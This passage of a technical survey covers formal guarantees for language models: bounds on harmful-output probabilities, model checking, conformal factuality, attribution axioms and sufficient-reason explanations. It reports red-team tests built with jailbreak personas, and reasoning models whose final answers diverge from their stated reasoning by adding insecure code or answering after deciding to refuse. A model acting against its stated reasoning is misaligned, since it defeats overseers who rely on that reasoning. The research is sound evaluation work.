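In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, and their checker looked for three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful response and bounded the probability of one between 0 and 5.2%. The search raised the lower bound to 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one response in 2.4 million. For a similar question to Microsoft's Phi-4, the lower bound was 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one response in 44 trillion.

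These bounds prove that the probability isn't zero, but few people would have assumed it was. They don't exclude a rate of several per cent, and they can never show that a prompt is safe. The responses that the search finds may be more useful than the bounds, because a developer can train the model on them. In Phi-4, the search found an odd token, "IAA", which was always among the ten most probable but rarely chosen, and which led to harmful text whenever the model used it. Sampling would hardly ever have found this.

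Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On the coding task, it certified 12 prompts as risky for one model and 13 for another, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. On the toxicity task, it certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47.

### Model checking with a truncated vocabulary

Model checking is an older technique for proving that a system with a finite number of states meets a specification. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) apply it to text by treating every partial response as a state. At each step they follow the most probable tokens until they have covered a share α of the probability or reached k tokens. All other tokens lead to a single end state. A standard model checker then computes the probability of properties such as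 "at some point the text contains a male term" or "the text stays readable throughout".

For the opening "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and a limit of five more tokens, Mistral-7B produced a male term with probability 0.0365 and a female term with probability 0.003. The model used to compute these probabilities had over 250,000 states, and building and checking it for the male terms took about 13 hours.

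Gross and colleagues call such results exact, which is true of the truncated process but not of the language model. If the program follows 80% of the probability at each of five steps, it may examine as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the total. The true probability of a male term is at least 0.0365, but the proof does not rule out a value as high as 0.7. In a test of readability over ten tokens, the program followed 60% of the probability at each step, so the examined share could have been below 1%. BEAVER also leaves out improbable tokens, but it adds their probability to the upper bound, so the user can see how much is missing.

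### From single prompts to a source of prompts

Bounds for single prompts can support a claim about a whole collection of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues built a collection of 4,096 to 10,000 prompts for each task by combining requests with system prompts that use jailbreak personas and instructions. They tested a random sample of 300 prompts from each collection. BEAVER certified 145 of the 300 email prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, so with 95% confidence it would certify between 42.6% and 54.1% of the whole email collection. The interval comes from the Clopper–Pearson formula, which randomised smoothing also uses.

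The lower end of the interval is also a lower bound on the share of prompts that are really risky, because every prompt certified as risky is risky. The upper end is not an upper bound on that share, because open prompts may be risky too. Of the 300 coding prompts for Qwen3-4B, 103 are certified as risky and 143 are open, so the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 34% to 82%.

The paper's introduction states that at least 42% of the prompts are risky for every task and model. Its detailed results support this only for email addresses, since the lowest bound is 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxicity.

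The percentages also depend on how the researchers built the collection, so the result does not carry over to ordinary users, who write different prompts. An attacker would presumably keep using whichever prompt works best, and a percentage does not limit how bad that prompt can be.

### Do answers follow from stated reasoning?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether the answers agree with the reasoning in two such models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. They sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of 10 prompts per task and ran BEAVER on the possible answers after each chain.

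When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, BEAVER certified the answer as risky in 6 of 103 cases for the DeepSeek model and 9 of 301 for the Qwen model. These shares are only lower bounds, because a refusal has many possible wordings, each below the tolerance. BEAVER certified only 45 of the DeepSeek answers and 1 of the Qwen answers as safe, so the true share of risky answers for the Qwen model could be anything from 3% to 99.7%.

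The mismatch was larger for insecure code. Among chains whose draft code passed the checker, BEAVER certified the final answer as risky in 11 of 49 cases for DeepSeek and 80 of 164 for Qwen. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer then added that line. These drafts passed because they were incomplete, so the result shows that reading the reasoning can miss a risk, but not that the model switched from secure to insecure code. Each task had only 10 prompts, so these rates may be quite different for other prompts. The section on faithfulness covers other evidence about stated reasoning.

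### Conformal prediction

BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, which many online services do not provide. Conformal prediction works with any model because it uses only a set of past examples with known correct answers, called the calibration set. It guarantees a level of coverage, which is the probability that a result for a new example meets a stated condition.

The method needs a score that is high when an answer looks unusual. Suppose there are 99 calibration examples and the acceptable error rate is 10%. The program computes the score of the right answer for each example and takes the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For a new question, it outputs every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold.

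To see why this works, add the new example's score for its right answer to the 99 others. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. With probability 90% it is among the lowest 90, and then it cannot exceed the threshold. In general, for n examples and error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the guarantee as

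1 − α ≤ probability that the output contains the right answer ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. The proof makes no assumption about the model or the quality of the score, but a useless score leads to a very long list of candidates.

The probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new questions. With 99 calibration examples, a threshold's long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky developer may get 85% instead of 90%.

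A question with a free-text answer has no fixed list of candidates. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2024) let the model generate candidates one after another and use the calibration set to decide when to stop. With the chosen probability, the resulting set contains at least one acceptable response, but the user still has to identify it.

### Removing claims until the coverage holds

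*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents conformal factuality, a method that gives the user a single response with the doubtful parts removed. It splits the response into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. Removing a claim makes the response less specific, so it is compatible with more possible facts, much as a longer list of candidates contains more possible answers.

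Someone marks the false claims in each calibration response. The response's score is the highest confidence among its false claims, because removing every claim at or below that level would leave only true ones. With 99 responses and a 10% error rate, the threshold is again the 90th smallest score. The program removes every claim at or below this threshold from new responses, and at least 90% of those responses then contain no false claim.

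For example, suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a new response has five claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. The program keeps the first two. If only the last claim was false, it has removed two true ones.

An empty response contains no false claims and counts as correct, so the guarantee can always be met, if necessary by deleting every claim. A coverage figure therefore means little without the share of claims kept. The method deletes every claim automatically when the calibration set is too small for the chosen error rate. With 99 calibration responses and an error rate of 0.5%, the threshold should be the 100th smallest score, which does not exist, so the only valid threshold removes every claim.

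Mohri and Hashimoto report guarantees of 80% to 90% on biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems while keeping most of the original output. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) states that how much output is kept depends on how well the score separates true claims from false ones and how many false claims the model makes.

An invented example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose every response contains one false claim, with confidence spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the confidence of true claims is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. A 10% error rate then requires a threshold of 0.9, and only 20% of true claims are kept. If a better model makes a false claim in only half of its responses, the threshold falls to 0.8 and 40% are kept. If instead a better confidence score spreads false claims evenly between 0 and 0.6, the threshold falls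 to 0.54 and 92% are kept.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) has a theorem about the second effect. The theorem compares the share of claims that an estimated score retains with the share that a perfect score would retain at the same threshold. The difference shrinks as the estimate's mean squared error falls, as long as not too many claims lie close to the threshold.

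*IntroConformal* (2026), which covers models that describe images, bounds the expected share of false claims among those that remain. A 10% limit on this share would allow every response to contain one false claim in ten, whereas conformal factuality would allow at most one response in ten to contain any false claim.

### Claims that depend on each other

Conformal factuality assumes that a response is correct whenever each of its claims is correct. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) questions this assumption for reasoning, where later steps rely on earlier ones. If the filter removes the second step of a proof and keeps the third, the third may be true but has lost its support. The paper therefore aims to keep sets of claims that are both factual and coherent.

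Filtered text can also read badly, so some systems have a language model rewrite it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that the rewriting can introduce new false claims. The guarantee covers the list of claims before rewriting, not the text the user reads. The paper instead proposes sampling responses from the model conditioned on their falling in a high-confidence region, which avoids the need to repair them afterward.

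### When the data or the checker is wrong

A person or a model must decide which claims in the calibration data are false. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes using a trained model to compare each claim with a reference text. The coverage then applies to claims that this model accepts. If the model misses a false claim in 8% of the filtered responses, a nominal coverage of 90% may be only 82% in practice.

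Coverage is also an average over questions, so it can hide much worse results for some of them. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) reports substantially lower correctness for subjects likely to be under-represented, even after filtering.

The ranking argument requires the new question and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails if the questions change, for example when a medical chatbot calibrated on questions from doctors starts taking questions from patients. It also fails if the developer updates the language model, because the new model may be confident about different mistakes. A fresh calibration set restores the guarantee, but someone has to check new answers by hand to find out that coverage has dropped, because the filter's output doesn't show it.

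An adversary can break the assumption without changing the model or the filter, by finding a few questions on which the filter fails and asking only those.

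## Word scores justified by axioms

The guarantees so far concern what a model outputs. An explanation is a claim about why the model gives that output. For text, it is often an attribution, which assigns a score to each word of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attributions relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of all the words. If "superb" has a score of 2 in a review, it accounts for 2 points of the difference between the model's predictions for the review and the baseline.

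Nobody has a list of correct word scores to check a method against. If a method gives a high score to "Tuesday", the model may rely on that word, or the method may have produced a wrong score. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish these cases. They therefore started from axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them.

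### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the n words of a text, and v(S) is the model's score when only the words in the set S are present. The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over all sets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in S come before i. In other words, one adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the score when word i arrives.

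Suppose a sentiment classifier gives 0 to an empty text, 0 to "not", −1 to "bad" and +1 to "not bad".

| Order | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "bad" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0 | +1 |
| "bad", then "not" | +2 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 0 |

"Bad" gets a score of zero, although deleting it lowers the output from 1 to 0, because its effect of +1 next to "not" cancels its effect of −1 on its own. A classifier that ignored "bad" and gave one point for "not" would have the same Shapley values, so a user who sees only the scores cannot tell the two classifiers apart.

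Calculating the values exactly requires running the model on all 2ⁿ partial versions of an n-word text, which is over a million for a 20-word review. Programs such as SHAP, the best-known implementation, therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of these partial texts.

### What the axioms determine

Four axioms single out the Shapley values:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction for the text and the prediction for the baseline.
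- Linearity: if one model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Dummy: a word that never changes the output, whatever other words are present, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two words that are interchangeable in every combination get equal scores.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies all the axioms. The classifier in the example is the sum of two simpler ones, one that outputs −1 whenever "bad" is present and one that outputs +2 whenever both words are present. In the first, "not" is a dummy, so it gets 0 and completeness gives −1 to "bad". In the second, the words are interchangeable and get 1 each. By linearity, the totals are 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Any table of scores for partial texts is a sum of parts like these, so the axioms determine every word's score.

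The theorem establishes that one rule meets the axioms, but not that its scores answer a user's question. For example, a user may want to know how much the output would fall without each word. It would fall by 2 without "not" and by 1 without "bad", and these drops add up to 3. Completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, so a method that reported these drops would violate the axiom.

The dummy axiom guarantees a score of zero for any word that has no effect, but some words that do have an effect can also score zero.

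### Integrated gradients

Gradients measure how fast the output changes with each input number. They take far less computation than Shapley values but can miss an important input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

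IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The exact scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the program can check whether it has used enough points by comparing its total with this difference. For text, the inputs are the coordinates of the embeddings, and a word's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores.

Integrated gradients also satisfies the four axioms, in versions for continuous inputs, but it can disagree with the Shapley values. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and these are 1 and 3 with baselines of 0, integrated gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley values attribute 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

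They nevertheless claimed a kind of uniqueness for their method. Each path from the baseline to the input gives an attribution method, and they claimed that these path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, which requires equal scores for networks that compute the same function. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

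*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the first of these claims is false as stated. The claim relies on a theorem about sharing costs, in which extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so the theorem doesn't transfer. Scoring along a path that doubles back also satisfies the axioms, and it can give a negative score to an input that only ever raises the output. The paper repairs the result by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if moving towards the input never lowers the output. The methods that remain are averages over paths that never double back, including the Shapley values and integrated gradients.

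Further axioms are needed to separate integrated gradients from Shapley values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves four uniqueness theorems for integrated gradients, each from a different set of axioms. One set includes proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For the cube of the sum and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives 16 and 48, while the Shapley values are 19 and 45. The coordinates of a word's embedding have no natural size, so it is hard to see why a user should prefer either division for them.

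### What replaces an absent word

Both methods need an input in which words are absent. Text has no neutral input like the black picture an image program can use, which is valid and looks empty to people. A program can delete the word or replace it with a blank marker or another word, and the scores depend on this choice. The table continues the invented example.

| Treatment of absent words | Neither | "not" only | "bad" only | Both | Score of "not" | Score of "bad" |
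|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Use a blank marker | 0 | −0.6 | −1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Put "great" for "bad", delete "not" | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the classifier rates "not" followed by a blank as mildly negative, which gives "bad" a positive score. In the third row, the baseline is the text "great". The classifier makes the same prediction for it as for "not bad", so there is no difference to explain and both words score zero. All three rows satisfy the axioms.

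For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is a zero vector. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input for a text network, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents complete unimportance.

The straight line from this baseline passes through inputs in which words are only partly present, which no user can type. Let a and b be the strengths of "not" and "bad", from 0 for absent to 1 for fully present. The following functions all give the four real texts their original scores.

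| Function | Score of "not" | Score of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| −b + 2ab | 1 | 0 |
| −b + 2ab² | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| −b + 2a²b | 4/3 | −1/3 |

Two networks can therefore give the same output for every text while integrated gradients gives "bad" a positive score in one and a negative score in the other. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to networks whose outputs also match on the faded words between the baseline and the text.

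### When scores do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some questions such scores guarantee nothing at all. Their theorem has four premises:

- The question is about local behaviour, meaning how the output responds when one input number moves a short distance from its current value. A user may ask whether the output rises or falls.
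- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score that its own function would give it. Shapley values and integrated gradients both qualify.
- The input number varies continuously, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the short distance.
- The class of possible models is rich. For each local behaviour in question, it contains models that behave this way nearby and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere.

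Suppose the user has any rule for inferring the behaviour from the scores. Its specificity is the probability that it recognises a model with one behaviour, and its sensitivity is the probability that it recognises a model with the other, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss reaches 0.5 + 0.5 without using the scores.

The proof relies on being able to change a model far from the input. Suppose a model takes a single number x, and its output at x = 0 is explained against a baseline of x = 2. Between −1 and 1, model A equals x, so it rises, and model B equals −x, so it falls. From x = 1, both run in a straight line to −1 at x = 2. With only one input, completeness fixes the score at f(0) − f(2) = 0 − (−1) = 1 for both models. The score is positive whether the output rises or falls near 0, and changing the value at x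 = 2 could produce any other score without affecting that behaviour.

A plain gradient doesn't depend on the baseline, and it gives the correct answer to the question if the movement is small enough. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete.

The theorem concerns worst-case models, so scores could still be informative about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the score has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of these curves. The researchers also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients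 and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a paper on clinical trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

### Do the premises fit language models?

None of these experiments used text, so whether the results apply to language models depends on whether the premises hold for them. Integrated gradients on embeddings fits the premise about continuous inputs, because a baseline of zeros is some distance from most word embeddings.

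When Shapley values score whole words, each word is either present or absent. The baseline is one of these two states, so it is within the range of a question about deleting the word. Interactions between words can still keep the score from answering that question. In the two-word text "not bad", the Shapley value of "bad" is the average of its effect next to "not" and its effect alone. A question about deleting "bad" concerns only the effect next to "not". Since the effect alone can be anything, any score is compatible with any answer.

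The premise about rich models holds exactly for large enough ReLU networks, which can reproduce any piecewise linear function. It doesn't carry over exactly to transformers because softmax is curved, although a close approximation would probably make the scores almost as unreliable. A user also has one trained model rather than an arbitrary member of the class, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training might favour models whose scores are informative. They found little sign of this in experiments on tables and images, but did not test text.

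They recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. To test whether a model is sensitive to an input, one can change that input at random repeatedly and observe the output. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of input, and a model counts as sensitive if its output changes by 0.01 when the input varies within a range of 0.05. By their formula, 5 queries detect sensitivity to a single input with a probability above 90%. For ten inputs that vary together, about 20,000 queries are needed.

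For text, direct queries are often easy. A user who wants to know what happens without "bad" can delete the word and run the model again. Testing each one-word deletion from a 20-word review takes only 20 extra runs, and a certificate whose perturbation set includes deletions can cover combinations of these deletions.

### Why transformers do not add up words

To predict a model's output after some words are removed, people often subtract those words' scores from the original output. This works if the model is additive, meaning it gives each word a fixed number of points and adds them up. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers cannot represent such models, apart from trivial cases.

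The proof uses the texts "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on. Attention averages the words' value vectors, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are, so the output never changes. An additive model that gives "perfect" 1.5 points would output 1.5, 3 and 4.5 for the first three texts. Adding layers doesn't change this, because each layer receives identical vectors and averages them again.

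This proof leaves out the vectors that mark each word's position. With them, a transformer could in theory count the words. Leemann and colleagues give a plausibility argument that a network of reasonable size could not learn to undo the averaging for all texts. They support it with experiments on unmodified BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 models. They trained these on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule for ten words. When the texts repeated "perfect", which was worth 1.5 points, the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while simpler networks without attention followed the rule. SHAP then overestimated the word's score in short texts and underestimated it in long ones.

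The proof also depends on comparing texts of different lengths. If a blank marker replaces each absent word, the length stays fixed, and a transformer that weights every position equally outputs the average of the words' values, which is an additive model. The result therefore applies when words are deleted, but not necessarily when they are masked.

Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative called SLALOM, which gives each word t two scores, a value v(t) and an importance s(t). Its prediction for a text is

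F = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(tⱼ)).

SLALOM gives each word two scores, a value and an importance. The value is the output for the word on its own, and the importance determines how much the word counts among others. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so other words outweighed it. Leemann and colleagues proved that a transformer can represent any SLALOM model, and that 2n − 1 runs are enough to recover the scores of n different words if the model has exactly this form. Real models don't, so the researchers fit the scores to thousands of altered texts.

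SLALOM cannot represent "not bad" either. Its prediction is a weighted average of the words' values, which are 0 and −1 here, so it cannot reach +1. Leemann and colleagues say that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

It still predicted the effect of removing up to ten words better than the other methods, with up to 70% less squared error than the next best. Another test changed IMDB reviews one word at a time, in order of score, which measures only how well a method ranks the words.

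| Method | Test result (lower is better) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SLALOM, fitted to each text | 0.032 | 3.77 |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | 0.032 | 11.56 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.041 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 0.094 | 3.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.502 | 0.02 |

*Average over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, from Leemann and colleagues. Relevance propagation passes the output back through the layers, and LIME fits an additive model to altered copies of the text.*

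SLALOM and SHAP tied, so the better predictions did not come with a better ranking. Integrated gradients did far worse than SHAP, although both satisfy the four axioms.

### Larger models

All these methods can explain a text generator if the user picks a number to explain, such as the probability of a particular next token. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a translation system, one output token at a time, using 100 to 1,000 gradient computations per token. A 200-token answer would take 20,000 to 200,000 of them at that rate. Shapley values require only the model's outputs, but evaluating one ordering of a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 model runs, and a stable average requires many orderings.

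Leemann and colleagues added a classifier to BLOOM-7.1B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and applied SLALOM to it. They compared the scores with words that people had marked as relevant in restaurant reviews. A marked word scored higher than an unmarked one about 74% of the time, which is within the range for the smaller models. This measures agreement with people's judgements, but a model may rely on other words. Other tests, such as changing the model's internal values, are needed to check whether the scores match its internal computation.

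### Rankings that change with retraining

Retraining a classifier on the same data may change its word scores, even if accuracy stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it follows the scores of the model it explains, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair. This meaning of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

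Suppose one trained model scores "not" higher than "bad" and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one word first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the practical question is how often retrained models disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue that they will disagree when two features are correlated and about equally useful, because training can then produce a model that relies on either one.

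In 52 of 77 public data sets, mostly tables, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of 20 retrained decision-tree models. For text, the researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT five times and ranked words by the attention they received. By the same 10% criterion, 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable, and the order of "not" and "bad" flipped in 40% of cases. With only five models, however, one disagreeing model is enough to exceed 10%. Across whole sentences, the word rankings were very similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.956.

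Caraker and colleagues call the text results preliminary and do not claim that their theorem extends to attention scores. They also say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is a misreading, since Shapley values satisfy both.

Their remedy is to average the scores over many retrained models and report a tie where the order is unclear. On a breast cancer dataset, the least stable pair of scores changed order 45% of the time with single models and still 30% of the time with averages over 25 models. For a large language model, even a few full training runs would be very expensive. The average also describes what models produced by the training procedure tend to rely on, which may differ from what the deployed model relies on.

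## Explanations proved sufficient or stable

A word score doesn't settle what would happen to the prediction if the other words changed. A sufficient reason does, because it is a subset of the input that fixes the prediction whatever the remaining words are, within a stated set. For a classifier f, a text x and a perturbation set B(x), a set S of words in the text is a sufficient reason if

for every x′ in B(x) that agrees with x on S: f(x′) has the same label as f(x).

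This is the robustness condition from the first section with some words held fixed, so any sound verifier can check it. The condition uses the label the model gave, even if that label is wrong, so a misclassified review also has sufficient reasons. These can help a developer find the mistake.

A sufficient reason stays sufficient when more words from the text are added to it, so the whole text is always a sufficient reason. The useful reasons are minimal, meaning that dropping any word would make them insufficient.

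### Reasons and the changes that break them

Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only when it contains at least two of the words "funny", "clever" and "moving". One review contains all three words, and its variants may lack any or all of them. Keeping "funny" and "clever" guarantees the positive label even without "moving", but keeping only "funny" doesn't, because the other two words may both be missing. The same is true of the other two pairs, so each of the three pairs is a minimal sufficient reason for the label.

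Deleting one of the three words leaves two, which is still enough to keep the label, but deleting any two changes it. The three pairs that are sufficient reasons for the label are therefore also the minimal deletions that change it. Any two pairs drawn from three words overlap, so every reason shares a word with every such deletion.

For any classifier and perturbation set, a set of words is a sufficient reason exactly when it shares a word with every change that flips the label. A change that shared no word with a sufficient reason would leave the reason intact, so it could not flip the label. Conversely, if a set shares a word with every change that flips the label, no such change leaves the set intact, so the set is sufficient. The minimal sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal sets that share a word with every label-flipping change, and the minimal label-flipping changes are the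 minimal sets that share a word with every sufficient reason. Ignatiev and colleagues established a general form of this relation, called hitting set duality, in 2019.

The example also shows that a prediction can have several minimal reasons. Someone who sees only "funny, clever" might conclude that "moving" played no part, although the classifier treats the three words alike and their Shapley values would be equal. The words in a sufficient reason are provably enough for the prediction, but other words may still be relevant.

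### Searching for the cheapest reason

La Malfa, Michelmore and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, developed the first method that finds provably sufficient and optimal reasons for text classifiers. The user assigns a weight to each word, and the method finds a sufficient reason with the lowest total weight. If all the weights are equal, this is a shortest reason. The guarantee holds when the embedding of each word outside the reason varies anywhere within a box around the embeddings of its k nearest neighbours, as in interval bound propagation.

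The size of the boxes determines how informative the explanation is. If they are so small that the prediction is certified even when every word can move within its box, the smallest sufficient reason contains no words. If they are too large, only the full text is sufficient. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest reason was already the entire review when each word could move by 0.1. An earlier method by Ignatiev and colleagues let the free inputs take any value, which would make most explanations of text useless because they would include every word.

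La Malfa and colleagues used two algorithms. One relies on the duality between reasons and changes. It collects counterexamples, altered inputs that change the label, and proposes the set of words with the lowest total weight that includes at least one changed word from each. A verifier then either proves that this set is sufficient or returns a new counterexample. For the three-word classifier, the search could run as follows.

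| Step | Proposed reason | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no words | delete "funny" and "clever" |
| 2 | "funny" | delete "clever" and "moving" |
| 3 | "clever" | delete "funny" and "moving" |
| 4 | "funny", "clever" | none, so the reason is sufficient |

The result is also a shortest reason, because every sufficient reason must include at least one word changed by each of the three counterexamples, and no single word is changed by all three. Counterexamples that change few words are the most useful. If the one in step 1 had deleted all three words, it would have shown only that the reason must contain at least one of them. The search often failed to finish when the boxes were large, so the researchers added an attack that produces batches of counterexamples that each change few words.

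The other algorithm looks for the highest-weight set of words that can all vary without changing the label. The remaining words form the reason. The algorithm builds the set one word at a time and backtracks when it cannot improve. Its running time is exponential in the worst case, although a good word order and extra checks reduce the search.

La Malfa and colleagues tested fully connected and convolutional networks on 40 texts of up to 100 words from SST, Twitter and IMDB. The explanations for more accurate networks tended to be more sensible, while those for weaker networks sometimes included words like "film" and "and".

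The method can also test for bias, which here means that changing only protected words, such as a director's name, can change the decision. A decision is biased in this sense exactly when every sufficient reason contains at least one protected word. Because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when words are added to it, the verifier can test for bias with a single check of whether the label can change when all the unprotected words are fixed. In some of the examples, every sufficient reason contained a proper name.

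### Sampled reasons under a verifier

Anchors, a popular explanation program from 2018, looks for a set of words that keeps the label the same in nearly all random variants of the text. An anchor's precision is the share of variants with the same label. La Malfa and colleagues used a verifier to check whether anchors were sufficient.

| Network and data | Average precision | Anchors that were sufficient |
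|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SST | 99.6% | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 97.5% | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, SST | 99.5% | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 97.1% | 5.4% |

*Boxes around the 15 nearest words for fully connected networks and the 25 nearest for convolutional ones, from La Malfa and colleagues.*

High precision doesn't rule out harmful variants, as with BERT in the second section. The two columns also cover different sets of inputs. Anchors replaces words with other words, while the boxes include points that are not the embedding of any word, so some of the failures may not correspond to any text a person could write. The search for a smallest reason can repair an anchor by adding the fewest words that make it sufficient.

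### The cost of finding a smallest reason

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) compares three definitions of sufficiency, which differ in what happens to the words outside the reason. It also proves how hard it is to find a reason with the fewest inputs for a ReLU network.

| Sufficiency | Words outside the reason | Finding a smallest reason |
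|---|---|---|
| Baseline | a fixed filler, such as a blank marker | NP-complete |
| Robust | anything in the perturbation set | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Probabilistic | random, with a limit on how often the label changes | NP^PP-hard |

Σ₂ᴾ is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. In an NP problem, the task is to decide whether a solution exists, and a proposed solution is quick to check. Here, the task is to decide whether there is a set of at most k words such that the label stays the same for every variant that keeps them. Checking even one proposed set is a full verification problem, which is itself hard. Computer scientists widely believe that Σ₂ᴾ contains problems harder than any in NP.

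Finding a reason close to the shortest length is also hard. For robust sufficiency, guaranteeing a reason within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) of the shortest is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for any positive ε, where n is the number of inputs. As ε shrinks, this factor approaches √n, which is 10 for 100 inputs and 100 for 10,000. These are worst-case results, so many ordinary networks and texts may be easier.

A minimal reason is much easier to find than a smallest one. A program can start with the whole text and try to free one word at a time. If the verifier proves that the label still holds, the word stays free. Otherwise, the program puts the word back in the reason. This takes one check per word, but the result depends on the order in which the program tries the words. Suppose a classifier labels a review "positive" when it contains either "superb" or both "funny" and "moving". For a review with all three words,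 a program that frees "superb" first ends with "funny, moving", although "superb" alone is sufficient. If the verifier is incomplete, the result is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary words.

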